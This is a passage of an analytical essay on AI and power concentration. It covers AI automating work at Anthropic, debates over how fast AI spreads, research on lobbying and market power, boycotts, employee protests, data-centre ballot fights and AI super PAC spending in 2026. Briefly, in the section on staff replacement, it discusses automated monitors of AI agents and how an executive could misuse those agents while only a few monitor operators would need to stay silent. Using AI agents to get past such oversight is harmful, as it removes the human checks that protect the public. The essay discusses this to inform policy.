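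These differences affect which remedies would work. An auditor looking for secret loyalties might catch a plotter, but would find nothing wrong with an economy in which every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A tax that gave everyone a share of AI profits would reduce the intelligence curse but would not stop a coup.

### How far AI has replaced staff

Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stayed as it was in December 2025, she would expect power to become no more concentrated than it has been in the past. AI has advanced a good deal since then. Anthropic stated in a securities filing, reported by Infobae in October 2026, that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But Anthropic's engineers still direct and review that work, so the figure does not measure how much the company depends on them.

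Anthropic tried to measure this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It used a scale on which AI may assist people, collaborate with them, lead the work while they supervise, or work alone. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it alone.

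Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and messages. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work was automated. A company has reason to exaggerate its product's abilities, and a model may misjudge its own contribution. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

A firm that could do without its staff is still some way off. Someone has to supervise the work that Claude leads, and one engineer's refusal to release a dangerous model may matter more than the automation of a thousand routine tasks. The figures also leave out lawyers, salespeople and the technicians who keep data centres running. Even a company with no employees would need suppliers. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia sold 83% of AI chips by value in early 2026, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most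 advanced semiconductors. Either could restrain an AI developer by refusing to supply it, though neither is accountable to the public.

Anthropic already relies mostly on software to monitor its AI agents. IT之家 reports that in August this software checked more than a billion decisions by the agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 conversation records a week and passes about 50 of them to human reviewers. Automated monitoring catches mistakes that no human team could find at that scale. However, an executive who wanted to misuse the agents would need silence from the few people who run the monitors, rather than from the thousands who would once have done the work.

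### The slow-diffusion objection

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took time to change the world. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless regulators find a safe way to shorten them. They argue that many AI executives and some of the executives' fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.

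They also doubt that AI is close to running research by itself. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, but they see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers by the most advanced AI agents. If their doubts are justified, companies will need many of their employees for years, and legislators will have time to respond.

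In the reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggested that the 2025 essay was popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its appeal but cannot show that it is wrong. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, largely agrees with Kapoor and colleagues but warns that organisations that hurry to redesign themselves can break controls they later wish they had kept. Approval chains, for instance, are an obstacle to AI, but they also let employees say no, so removing them to gain speed may remove a check as well.

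A more serious problem is that AI developers face fewer obstacles to adopting AI than hospitals do. They know the technology better than anyone and need no regulator's permission to automate their own research. Claude's share of the work Anthropic measured rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. AI could therefore spread slowly through the economy while a few developers quickly come to depend much less on their staff. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that the share rose because some tasks are easy to check, and that the last quarter of the work will be harder to automate than the first.

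Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs no more than gradual progress, so slow change does not refute it either. A country that takes 40 years to automate most work would still have to decide how people without jobs will keep their influence. The extra time would be an advantage if its institutions use it.

### Would people resist in time?

Almost everyone, including most of today's rich and powerful, would lose if a few people took control. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that theories of gradual disempowerment describe many ways in which a problem can make itself worse but none in which people fight back. Jedlička compares the likely reaction to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money. People who expect AI to take their jobs may likewise strike, protest or elect politicians hostile to AI before that happens, and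 so change the outcome.

Hadshar accepts that resistance is possible and that AI could help large numbers of people coordinate. But she worries that people may not understand what is happening until it is too late, especially if events move quickly and they rely on biased AI for advice. Some changes are also hard to organise against. If companies automate by hiring fewer juniors, as Drago and Laine expect, many of the people who lose out will never have been hired, so they won't be able to strike.

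Jedlička's objection is most persuasive about the next few years, while employers still need most of their staff and governments still need workers' taxes. Workers could use that time to demand seats on boards or voting shares in a public fund. Unlike the threat of a strike, a right to vote on a company's decisions would remain after the company stopped needing its workers, as long as courts were willing and able to enforce it.

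## Does market power turn into political power?

Brandeis's followers and many people who fear AI companies assume that a company with enough market power can convert it into political power. If companies could simply buy policy, we would expect them to spend heavily on politics. They spend remarkably little, and since the 1970s economists have disagreed about why.

### Why companies spend so little on politics

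In 1972, American election campaigns cost about $200 million, while politicians controlled subsidies, taxes and contracts worth far more. The economist Gordon Tullock wondered why companies did not bid the price of a political favour up towards its value. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder took up his question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). The 2000 elections cost about $3 billion, and the federal government spent about $1.8 trillion that year. Companies may not give their own funds to federal candidates, but their managers can pool personal donations in a political action committee, or PAC. Many of the largest companies did not have one, and few PACs gave candidates as much as the law allowed.

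Companies spend more on lobbying than on donations, but they spend little of their revenue on either. McCarty and Shahshahani calculate that the average sector of the American economy spends about 0.02% of its revenue on lobbying the federal government, and that about one firm in 200 lobbies at all.

The returns on lobbying can look enormous. *Democracy for Sale* (Showalter 2021), a report for the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, cites a study of companies that lobbied for a single tax break. They spent $283 million and saved $62.5 billion, or more than $220 for every dollar spent. But that figure is an average, and a high average return doesn't mean that spending more would pay. A company's first million dollars may get it a hearing, for example, while later spending adds nothing. Studies of successful lobbying also leave out the money companies spent on bills that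 failed.

Ansolabehere and his co-authors concluded that donations buy little influence. They reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress, and in roughly three-quarters of the results donations had no significant effect or seemed to move votes against what donors wanted. Legislators mostly followed their party, their own beliefs and their voters. Most campaign money came from individuals, who on this account give because they like taking part in politics, not because they expect a favour. But votes in Congress are public, and a company may not need one to get a small change to a bill or a lenient inspector.

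Other economists think political influence is valuable but costs firms little. Olson's free-rider problem keeps spending down where many firms would share the benefit. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan proposed in 2013 that donors also rely on threats. A company can warn a legislator that it will fund her opponent, and if she gives way, it never has to pay. Some political spending may also be disguised as charity. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 6% of American corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, or two and a half times what corporate PACs gave.

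Companies seem to keep fairly steady lobbying budgets rather than spend more whenever they want a particular policy. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks had more at stake than usual because Congress was about to rewrite the rules of banking. Yet McCarty and Shahshahani found that the finance sector's share of all lobbying fell in 2008 and 2009 and rose only slightly in 2010. The sector moved its lobbyists onto banking questions without spending much more overall. McCarty and Shahshahani found the same pattern among drug makers and health insurers during the debate over President Obama's health care law.

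### Concentrated industries do not lobby more

McCarty and Shahshahani analysed nearly a million federally required lobbying reports, covering more than 42,000 organisations. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the firms' percentage shares of a market. A market of ten equal firms scores 1,000, because each firm contributes 10 squared, and a market of two equal firms scores 5,000. Applied to shares of lobbying money, the same index shows whether a few organisations do most of a sector's lobbying.

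Across 12 broad sectors, lobbying was somewhat less concentrated where markets were more concentrated, though in many versions of the test the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. More concentrated sectors also did not spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying, although they should have if having fewer firms solves Olson's free-rider problem.

The researchers then studied individual listed companies, using about 76,000 observations. When a company's revenue grew by 1%, its lobbying spending grew by about 0.7%. At that rate, a company that became ten times as large would spend about five times as much on lobbying, so lobbying would take up a smaller share of its revenue. Lobbying spending grew with revenue at almost the same rate for the four largest firms in each sector as for the others.

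The comparison of sectors is crude. McCarty and Shahshahani had no usable figures on concentration for eight of the 20 sectors, including manufacturing, which spends the most on lobbying. The other figures come from an economic census that takes place only every five years, so they had to reuse each set of results for several years. The sectors are also very broad. "Information", for example, includes newspapers, phone companies and search engines, and a company could monopolise one of these markets without much changing the sector's measured concentration.

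### Mergers are followed by more lobbying

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti studied mergers, which change the number of competitors on a known date. They followed about 15,000 companies, most of them publicly traded, from 1999 to 2017. A buyer usually takes over its target's lobbyists, so its lobbying spending would rise even if nothing else changed. To avoid mistaking this for an increase in lobbying, they treated companies that would eventually merge as a single unit from the start. If one company had spent $300,000 and the other $100,000, a merged company that spent $400,000 would count as unchanged. They also adjusted for the companies' combined revenue.

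On average, a merger was followed by about $140,000 a year in extra lobbying, with a margin of error from roughly $27,000 to $250,000. The increase was larger when the companies were big or came from the same industry. Merged companies also became more likely to open their first in-house lobbying office, and companies that open one tend to keep it. Campaign donations seemed to rise too, but the increase wasn't clear in every version of the test.

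The mergers may not have caused the increase, because companies choose to merge. A company that plans to expand into a heavily regulated business might buy a competitor and hire lobbyists for the same reason. Cowgill and his co-authors therefore tried a second method. Mergers come in waves, so they used the waves in the industries where each company earned its revenue to predict how many mergers it would make. They then estimated the increase using only the predicted number, and found that it was about $300,000 a year. Across the two methods, the increase was between 15% and 35% of what the merging companies had been spending.

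The second method does not remove the difficulty entirely, because a merger wave can follow a change in regulation that would give companies a reason to lobby whether or not they merged. Reassuringly, lobbying did not surge in the six months before a merger, as it would have if companies were mainly seeking approval for the deal. The first method also gave similar results after accounting for anything that affected a whole industry at a particular time.

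Their explanation, which Bennett and Claassen share, is that competition reduces what companies gain from government help. In their model, the price of a product is *A* + *R* − *Q*, where *A* reflects the size of the market, *Q* is the quantity sold and *R* is the help that regulation gives existing firms, for instance by taxing imports. Each unit costs 1 to make. Two competing firms together earn (2/9)(*A* + *R* − 1)², while a merged firm earns (1/4)(*A* + *R* − 1)². A small increase in *R* is therefore worth one-eighth more to the merged firm than to the two competitors combined, so the merged firm will spend more to get it.

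In their 2021 draft, Cowgill and colleagues also modelled the opposite case, in which companies that had lobbied against each other spend less once they merge. The rise in spending they found therefore suggests that merging companies mostly wanted the same things from the government. The increase is modest, perhaps the cost of one more employee in Washington. Their data do not show what the companies lobbied for or whether they got it.

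### How both findings can be true

The two sets of results appear to conflict. By McCarty and Shahshahani's figures, a company that doubles in size spends about 1.6 times as much on lobbying. If a merger only combined the revenue of two equal firms, their joint lobbying should therefore fall by about a fifth, but Cowgill and colleagues found that it rises.

The most likely reason is that a merger also removes a competitor. A phone maker that grows by buying a rival keeps more of the benefit of a law that helps the industry than one that grows by selling more phones, because it has one fewer rival to compete that benefit away. McCarty and Shahshahani measured how lobbying responds to revenue, whatever the source of the growth, while Cowgill and colleagues held revenue constant and measured what happens when there is one fewer firm.

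The effect of mergers on lobbying may also be too small to detect in a whole sector. The information sector spent about $280 million a year on federal lobbying. If a hundred mergers each added $140,000, spending would rise by $14 million, or 5%, which could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of 12 sectors.

Lobbying can also grow without becoming more concentrated. If two hospital chains merge and their trade association then lobbies harder, the industry spends more but the merged chain's share may not change. Cowgill and colleagues found signs of this. Trade associations spent more on lobbying after mergers in their industry. Industries as a whole also appeared to spend more, though the evidence for this is weaker. Mergers can therefore add to business lobbying in Washington even if small firms have kept their place there, but neither finding is evidence of whose lobbying succeeds.

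### A dispute between two campaigners

Showalter drew a stronger conclusion from thinner evidence, comparing concentration and lobbying among internet companies, drug makers, and oil and gas producers over about two decades. Lobbying tended to rise three or four years after concentration did. Showalter suggests that companies need this long to earn higher profits and spend them on lobbying, and concludes that monopoly threatens representative democracy.

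The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank founded by Robert Atkinson, the defender of big business, replied in *Oops! It Turns Out Aggressive Antitrust Would Increase Business Lobbying* (2023). It pointed out that the internet industry was growing quickly and that all three industries faced new regulation, either of which could explain the extra lobbying. Showalter also puts Oracle, which sells business software, in the same market as Facebook by counting both as internet companies.

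ITIF's best criticism is that Showalter tried several delays between profits and lobbying and kept those that fitted best. In one case, the relationship was no stronger than chance would produce 60% of the time with a three-year delay, but highly significant with a four-year delay. Companies are unlikely to turn profits into lobbying on so exact a schedule, and anyone who tries enough delays will eventually find one that fits by chance.

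ITIF's own figures are not much better. Among the 200 American companies with the highest revenue in 2021, the larger ones spent more on lobbying but a slightly smaller share of their revenue, which agrees with McCarty and Shahshahani. ITIF also examined 25 of the largest mergers between 2000 and 2019. Two years after a merger, the combined company spent on average $1.6 million less on lobbying than the two companies had spent in the year before the merger.

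This contradicts Cowgill and colleagues, whose evidence is much stronger. They studied far more mergers and compared the merging companies with companies that did not merge, whereas ITIF had no comparison group. Regulators are also most likely to question the largest mergers. If those companies spent unusually heavily on lobbying for approval in the year before the merger, their spending would have fallen afterwards anyway. ITIF concedes that its figures do not establish cause. Even if break-ups would increase lobbying, as ITIF concludes, antimonopolists might prefer ten companies that argue with one another to one that speaks for the whole industry.

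### Bank concentration and democracy in 120 countries

Lobbying is at most a means of weakening democracy. In *Enemy of the (democratic) state* (2025), Katic and Mizruchi looked for an effect of concentrated economic power on democracy itself, using data on 120 countries from 1988 to 2010. They measured democracy by the Polity score, which runs from −10 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). They measured concentrated economic power by the share of a country's commercial bank assets that its three largest banks held, which averaged 78%.

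Canada and Sweden have long combined a few dominant banks with secure democracies, so a simple comparison of countries could mislead. Katic and Mizruchi's model includes a constant for each country (a fixed effect), which removes any difference that does not change over time. It therefore tests whether a country becomes less democratic after its own banks become more concentrated:

*D*ₜ = *γD*ₜ₋₁ + *βC*ₜ₋₁ + controls + country constant

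Here *D* is the democracy score, *C* is the three banks' share and *t* is the year. The controls include income, growth, inequality, natural resources, literacy and conflict. The equation includes last year's score because democracy changes slowly, and because this helps separate the effect of concentration from that of how democratic the country already was.

They estimated *β* at −0.78, so if the three largest banks' share rose from 60% to 80%, the democracy score would be about 0.16 points lower the next year. If the banks kept their larger share, the loss would build up, because about three-quarters of each year's change carries over into the next (*γ* is 0.74). The total loss would approach 0.2 × 0.78 / (1 − 0.74), or 0.6 points on a 21-point scale.

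That is a small effect. South Korea, one of Katic and Mizruchi's examples, saw its score rise from −5 in 1981 to 6 in 1990. Over the first six of those years, the hundred largest firms' share of manufacturing sales fell from 46% to 39%. Even if industrial concentration mattered as much as bank concentration does in the model, a fall of that size would eventually add only about a quarter of a point to the score.

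Katic and Mizruchi argue that the true effect could be more than twice as large, partly because bank concentration varies so little in their data. This argument is doubtful, because little variation in a cause makes the estimate of its effect less precise, but not necessarily too low.

The estimate only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and it is sensitive to the choice of measure. When Katic and Mizruchi used the three largest manufacturers instead of the three largest banks, the effect was still negative but no longer significant. The same happened with two other measures of bank concentration. They attribute this to the smaller samples. The results came closer to significance when they filled in missing years by drawing straight lines between the known ones, but the filled-in values add no new information.

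### Do banks measure corporate power?

Katic and Mizruchi chose banks mainly because figures on them exist for so many countries, but also because banks decide which companies get credit. Mizruchi's earlier research found that American companies with ties to the same banks tended to support the same candidates. Countries with concentrated banking also tend to have concentrated industries.

The measure is still a poor proxy for corporate power. In the United States, it rose as banking became more concentrated, even though the ties between large companies' boards were weakening and business was becoming less united. In countries where the state owns the largest commercial bank, a high figure could reflect the government's power over business.

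The same possibility makes it hard to tell cause from effect. An autocrat may encourage banks to merge for the same reason that the politician in Ducci and Miller's model would rather face three taxi companies than 3,000 drivers. Katic and Mizruchi tested for this by reversing their equation, and found that a fall in democracy was followed by more concentrated banking. They argue that this reverse effect is much smaller, but they compare the effect of a one-point change on the democracy scale with the effect of raising bank concentration from 0 to 100%.

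A fairer comparison uses a typical change in concentration and in democracy, measured in standard deviations (a gauge of how widely figures vary). By the paper's rounded figures, a typical rise in concentration lowers democracy by about 0.02 to 0.07 standard deviations, and a typical rise in democracy lowers concentration by about 0.03 to 0.12. Democracy's effect on concentration is at least as large as the reverse. But it fades after about five years, while concentration's effect on democracy lasts for ten, and this difference in duration is a better argument for the paper's interpretation.

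Katic and Mizruchi also tried to isolate the effect of concentration by using only the part of it that inflation predicts. This would work if inflation affected democracy only through the banks, but high inflation can bring down a government by itself. They accept that they have not ruled out reverse causation.

In any case, the results may have little bearing on rich democracies, because the effect seemed weaker in richer countries. It was clear in countries with above-average corruption and absent in those with less. Mizruchi has even argued elsewhere that American democracy worked better in the three decades after 1945, when large companies were relatively united, than it has since.

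### From spending to results

Zingales thinks we should judge companies by what they get, and lobbying budgets can be a poor guide to that. Farming accounts for only 0.3% of American lobbying money, yet the farm lobby is famously strong. McCarty and Shahshahani suggest that it doesn't need to spend much because it faces little organised opposition. Lobbying records also leave out other routes to influence, such as the money AI companies and their investors spent on the 2026 elections.

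Katic and Mizruchi review some older studies that looked directly at what concentrated industries obtained from government. Lester Salamon and John Siegfried found that among 110 American industries in 1963, those with larger firms paid lower tax rates. David Jacobs found that corporate taxes between 1948 and 1978 were lower when the hundred largest manufacturers held a larger share of the sector's assets. Dennis Quinn and Robert Shapiro could not reproduce that result with different measures, although they found lower taxes when there were more corporate PACs. In a study of 35 industries, Daniel Esty and Richard Caves found that the more concentrated ones were more successful at getting bills passed or blocked. These studies addressed the right question, but their samples were small and they had little means of separating the effect of concentration from other differences between industries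 or decades.

More recent work has better data on outcomes. Thomas Lambert (2019) examined American commercial and savings banks and found that regulators were about 45% less likely to take enforcement action against those that lobbied. These banks also took more risks and performed worse than the others, so Lambert thinks regulatory capture is a more likely explanation than that careful banks both lobby and obey the rules. He used statistical methods to allow for the fact that banks choose whether to lobby, but no such method is certain to succeed.

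Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang (2020) studied visitor records from the Obama White House from 2009 to 2015. Companies whose executives met senior officials saw their share prices rise slightly more than expected around the meeting, and they tended to win more government contracts afterwards. The White House may have invited executives whose companies were already doing well, which would produce the same pattern. Donald Trump's unexpected victory in 2016 provides a check, because it made contacts in the Obama administration much less valuable. Shares in companies with those contacts then did worse than shares in similar companies without them, which suggests that investors had valued access.

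Studies by Lambert and by Brown and Huang provide evidence for one half of the Medici vicious circle, in which political activity brings rewards. Neither tested whether a company with market power gets more for its efforts than an equally large company with many competitors. Cowgill and colleagues provide evidence for the other half, in which market power leads to political activity, but nobody has yet followed the same companies through both. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than antimonopolists usually make. Large companies lobby more than small ones, mergers probably increase total lobbying, and lobbying sometimes brings rewards. Nobody has yet shown that market power itself, as distinct from size, wins companies better treatment from a democratic government.

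Banking would be a good place to test whether firms gain political power from market power or from size alone, because banks merge often and regulators make many similar decisions about them. Some mergers join two banks that compete in the same towns, while others join banks in different regions and leave each town with as many competitors as before. Both make a bank larger, but only the first gives it more market power. Researchers could check whether regulators became more lenient after the first kind of merger than after the second. They would have to compare banks with similar violations, such as the same shortfall in capital, because regulators often inspect larger banks more closely. If leniency increased equally after both kinds of merger, size would be the likelier cause, and a policy that only protected competition would not address it.

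## Can large firms withstand public pressure?

Customers, employees and neighbours can put pressure on a company without waiting for a government to act. Even if a regulator treats a bank leniently, its customers can leave, its best staff can quit, and residents can vote against its plans to build in their town. Their success depends on how much the company needs them and, often, on how many people are paying attention.

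### Customers who leave

Boycotts seldom cost a company much money. The sociologist Brayden King studied 133 boycotts that the American national press covered between 1990 and 2005, and found that about a quarter of the companies made some public concession. Companies were more likely to concede if the coverage was heavy, or if their sales or reputation had already been falling. King argues that executives concede because they fear damage to the company's image more than lost sales. The success rate for all boycotts is probably below a quarter, because most never reach a national newspaper.

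A boycott can even raise its target's sales for a short time. In July 2020 the head of Goya Foods, which sells beans and other staples of Latin American cooking, praised President Trump, and Trump's opponents stopped buying its products. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought more, but sales returned to normal within three weeks. Bud Light did much worse in 2023, when conservatives boycotted it for working with a transgender influencer. The same researchers estimated that its sales over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years. Bud Light drinkers could switch easily, because similar beers were on the same shelf at about the same price.

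Customers can punish a company most easily when it has close competitors, which is when it has the least market power. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest hate speech on the site. Facebook had millions of smaller advertisers, many with no good alternative, and its revenue that quarter was 22% higher than a year before.

People who dislike OpenAI can leave more easily, because several companies offer similar chatbots. The organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT object to the political donations of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among other things. On their campaign site, Bleeding the Future, they say they inspired millions of people to delete ChatGPT. Even five million departures would be about 0.4% of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September. A boycott over one company's donations can still achieve something by sending its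 customers to a rival, but it would do nothing for people who object to the whole industry.

### Users as allies

Satisfied customers may be more useful to a company than lobbyists. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue that platforms such as Amazon, Google and Uber have a kind of power that most older companies lacked. Millions of people rely on these platforms every day and would quickly notice if a new law made them worse. A politician who regulates a popular app therefore risks annoying her own voters, not just the company's owners, and the company can reach those voters through the app.

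In 2015, when New York Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of Uber's fleet, the company added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits they could supposedly expect under his plan and invited them to complain to the city. De Blasio dropped the plan within days. In 2020, Uber and other app companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, and about 59% of voters supported it.

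Culpepper and Thelen expect alliances between platforms and their customers to weaken when customers start to think as citizens rather than as consumers. New York limited Uber's fleet in 2018, after years of worsening traffic and the suicides of several drivers in financial trouble. By then, Uber's customers had the traffic and the drivers' hardship to consider as well as how long they would wait for a car.

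AI companies have many users but have struggled to turn them into allies, at least over data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI models. A ChatGPT user in Ohio who votes against a data centre won't lose access to ChatGPT. The company can't threaten her with worse service as convincingly as Uber could threaten its users, because the computers can be anywhere.

### Employees who object

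In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But the Pentagon found other suppliers, and Google withdrew the promise in 2025. When employees held sit-ins in April 2024 over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract.

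Far fewer employees joined the sit-ins than had signed the Maven letter, which may explain much of the difference. Google had also laid off 12,000 people in 2023, so an engineer who resigned in protest could no longer be sure of finding an equally good job. Employees have the most influence when they are scarce and many of them agree, and they will have less if AI can do their work.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. Asking a government makes sense because a company that slowed down alone might fall behind its rivals.

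In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. The letter may have encouraged them, but executives can easily support a slowdown that would bind their competitors too. Employees would learn more about their power over a company by demanding that it alone give up a profitable product.

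### Towns that refuse data centres

Neighbours have recently put more effective pressure on large firms than customers or staff have. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American data-centre projects that stopped and $46 billion that fell behind schedule amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Some of the delays may have had other causes. Public opinion on data centres had turned from cautious optimism to hostility among supporters of both parties by August 2026, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). People worried about electricity prices and water, and doubted that data centres would bring many jobs.

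On 3 November, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, as Stanciuc reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a $1 billion data centre for Meta. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to add an extra review of industrial projects. All ten Ohio cities and villages that voted on charter amendments supported by a local campaign group passed them, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

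These votes are strong evidence of what people in those places wanted, because voters were judging data centres directly rather than a candidate with many other policies. However, opponents tend to get measures onto the ballot where they are already numerous, so the results do not show how a randomly chosen town would have voted. Still, in an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community.

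A town has more power over a data centre than a customer has over a chatbot because the company needs the town's land, water and electricity. If only a few towns refuse, the company can build in another one, but it has a bigger problem when whole states refuse. In September Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. He then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the speed of construction and promised a moratorium until the state passed new laws. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States is in states likely to restrict data centres.

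Local control of this kind is effective but narrow. A town council can refuse planning permission, but it can't decide how a company tests its models or what it does with users' data. If the company builds elsewhere or pays more for electricity, the council has protected its residents, but the company is still not accountable to them for anything else.

### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper concluded that managers in several rich countries usually got the takeover rules they wanted, whichever party governed, because most voters had no interest in takeovers. Politicians had little to gain by learning the details, so they relied on managers' expertise and often let business representatives help draft the rules. Journalists who lacked the expertise to challenge these representatives tended to repeat their arguments.

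Culpepper calls this quiet politics. Business loses much of its advantage when voters begin to care about an issue, because a politician who sides with an unpopular company may lose her seat, and a rival can win votes by attacking the company. Expertise is still useful, but it no longer decides the outcome. Similarly, the political scientist Mark Smith found in *American Business and Political Power* (2000) that American companies are most united on prominent, ideologically divisive issues, and that Congress tends to follow public opinion on these issues. A united business lobby can therefore be weaker than a single company asking for an obscure tax break.

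The theory also suggests that a company spending money on an election should try to influence who wins without drawing attention to what it wants. The cryptocurrency industry did this in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that its super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates, put tens of millions of dollars into advertisements that avoided mentioning crypto. One of their targets, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, lost his seat, and Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC, took credit, so other politicians could see that the same might happen to them.

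AI companies began to copy this method just as their industry was becoming harder to ignore. People rarely notice takeover law unless they look for it, but they can see a data centre beside their town, and it may affect their electricity bills. According to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres by early September.

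### What AI and crypto companies bought in 2026

Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million on the 2026 congressional elections, according to calculations in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Crypto accounted for about $170 million. AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

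Most of the AI money came through two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national AI law that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards, but it too depended partly on money from a company with a stake in the rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated nonprofit, as Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

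Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on condition that it not spend the money on elections. That condition has some value, but a group that receives $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns. Other advocates of regulation spent money too. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against a Republican in North Carolina whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, and she lost.

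Both networks mostly backed winners in primaries, where a party's voters choose its candidate. CNBC reported during the primary season that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won, with two still waiting for their elections. Public First's nonprofit had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one. But many of these candidates would have won anyway, and the industries often failed when they tried to change a result. In Illinois, AI and crypto companies spent nearly $20 million on the March Democratic primaries and mostly lost (Brown, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, 2026).

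The most expensive AI contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had helped write a New York law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told both camps that he would not take his cues from either (Fortune, 2026). Leading the Future therefore kept Bores out of Congress, but the primary went to another supporter of regulation. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If he was right, the network damaged its own cause by drawing attention to the issue.

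Leading the Future became more careful afterwards. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were almost certain to win. Its largest spending in a competitive race was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

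### Safe seats and close races

Fairshake claimed after the election that its side had won 86 of the 93 races where it spent money. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, including primaries. About half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost.

A high success rate is weak evidence of influence if a group chooses races that are nearly decided. Someone who backed 100 candidates, each with a 95% chance of winning, should expect about 95 victories without influencing any voters. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted the general-election races that were in doubt. Crypto or AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 to produce a winner. Across those 12 races, the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million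 on the winning side.

The Ohio Senate race dominates these totals. Crypto companies spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. Without that race, the two industries would have spent at most about $11 million on the losing side, much less than on the winning side. The number of defeats is better evidence than the money, since the industries also lost eight of the other 11 races.

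The headline defeat of "crypto and AI" in close general-election races was mostly a defeat for crypto, because so little of AI companies' money went to those races. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that AI groups had devoted only 5% of their direct spending to them.

People in the two industries described the results more favourably. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders did not see the results as a verdict on big technology companies or data centres. A PoliticsHome opinion article, *Talk of a midterm ‘techlash’ is overblown* (2026), takes a similar view but argues that voters need to feel the benefits of technology. But in October, Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, though most Republicans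 backed by either AI network in close races lost.

### Why the candidates lost

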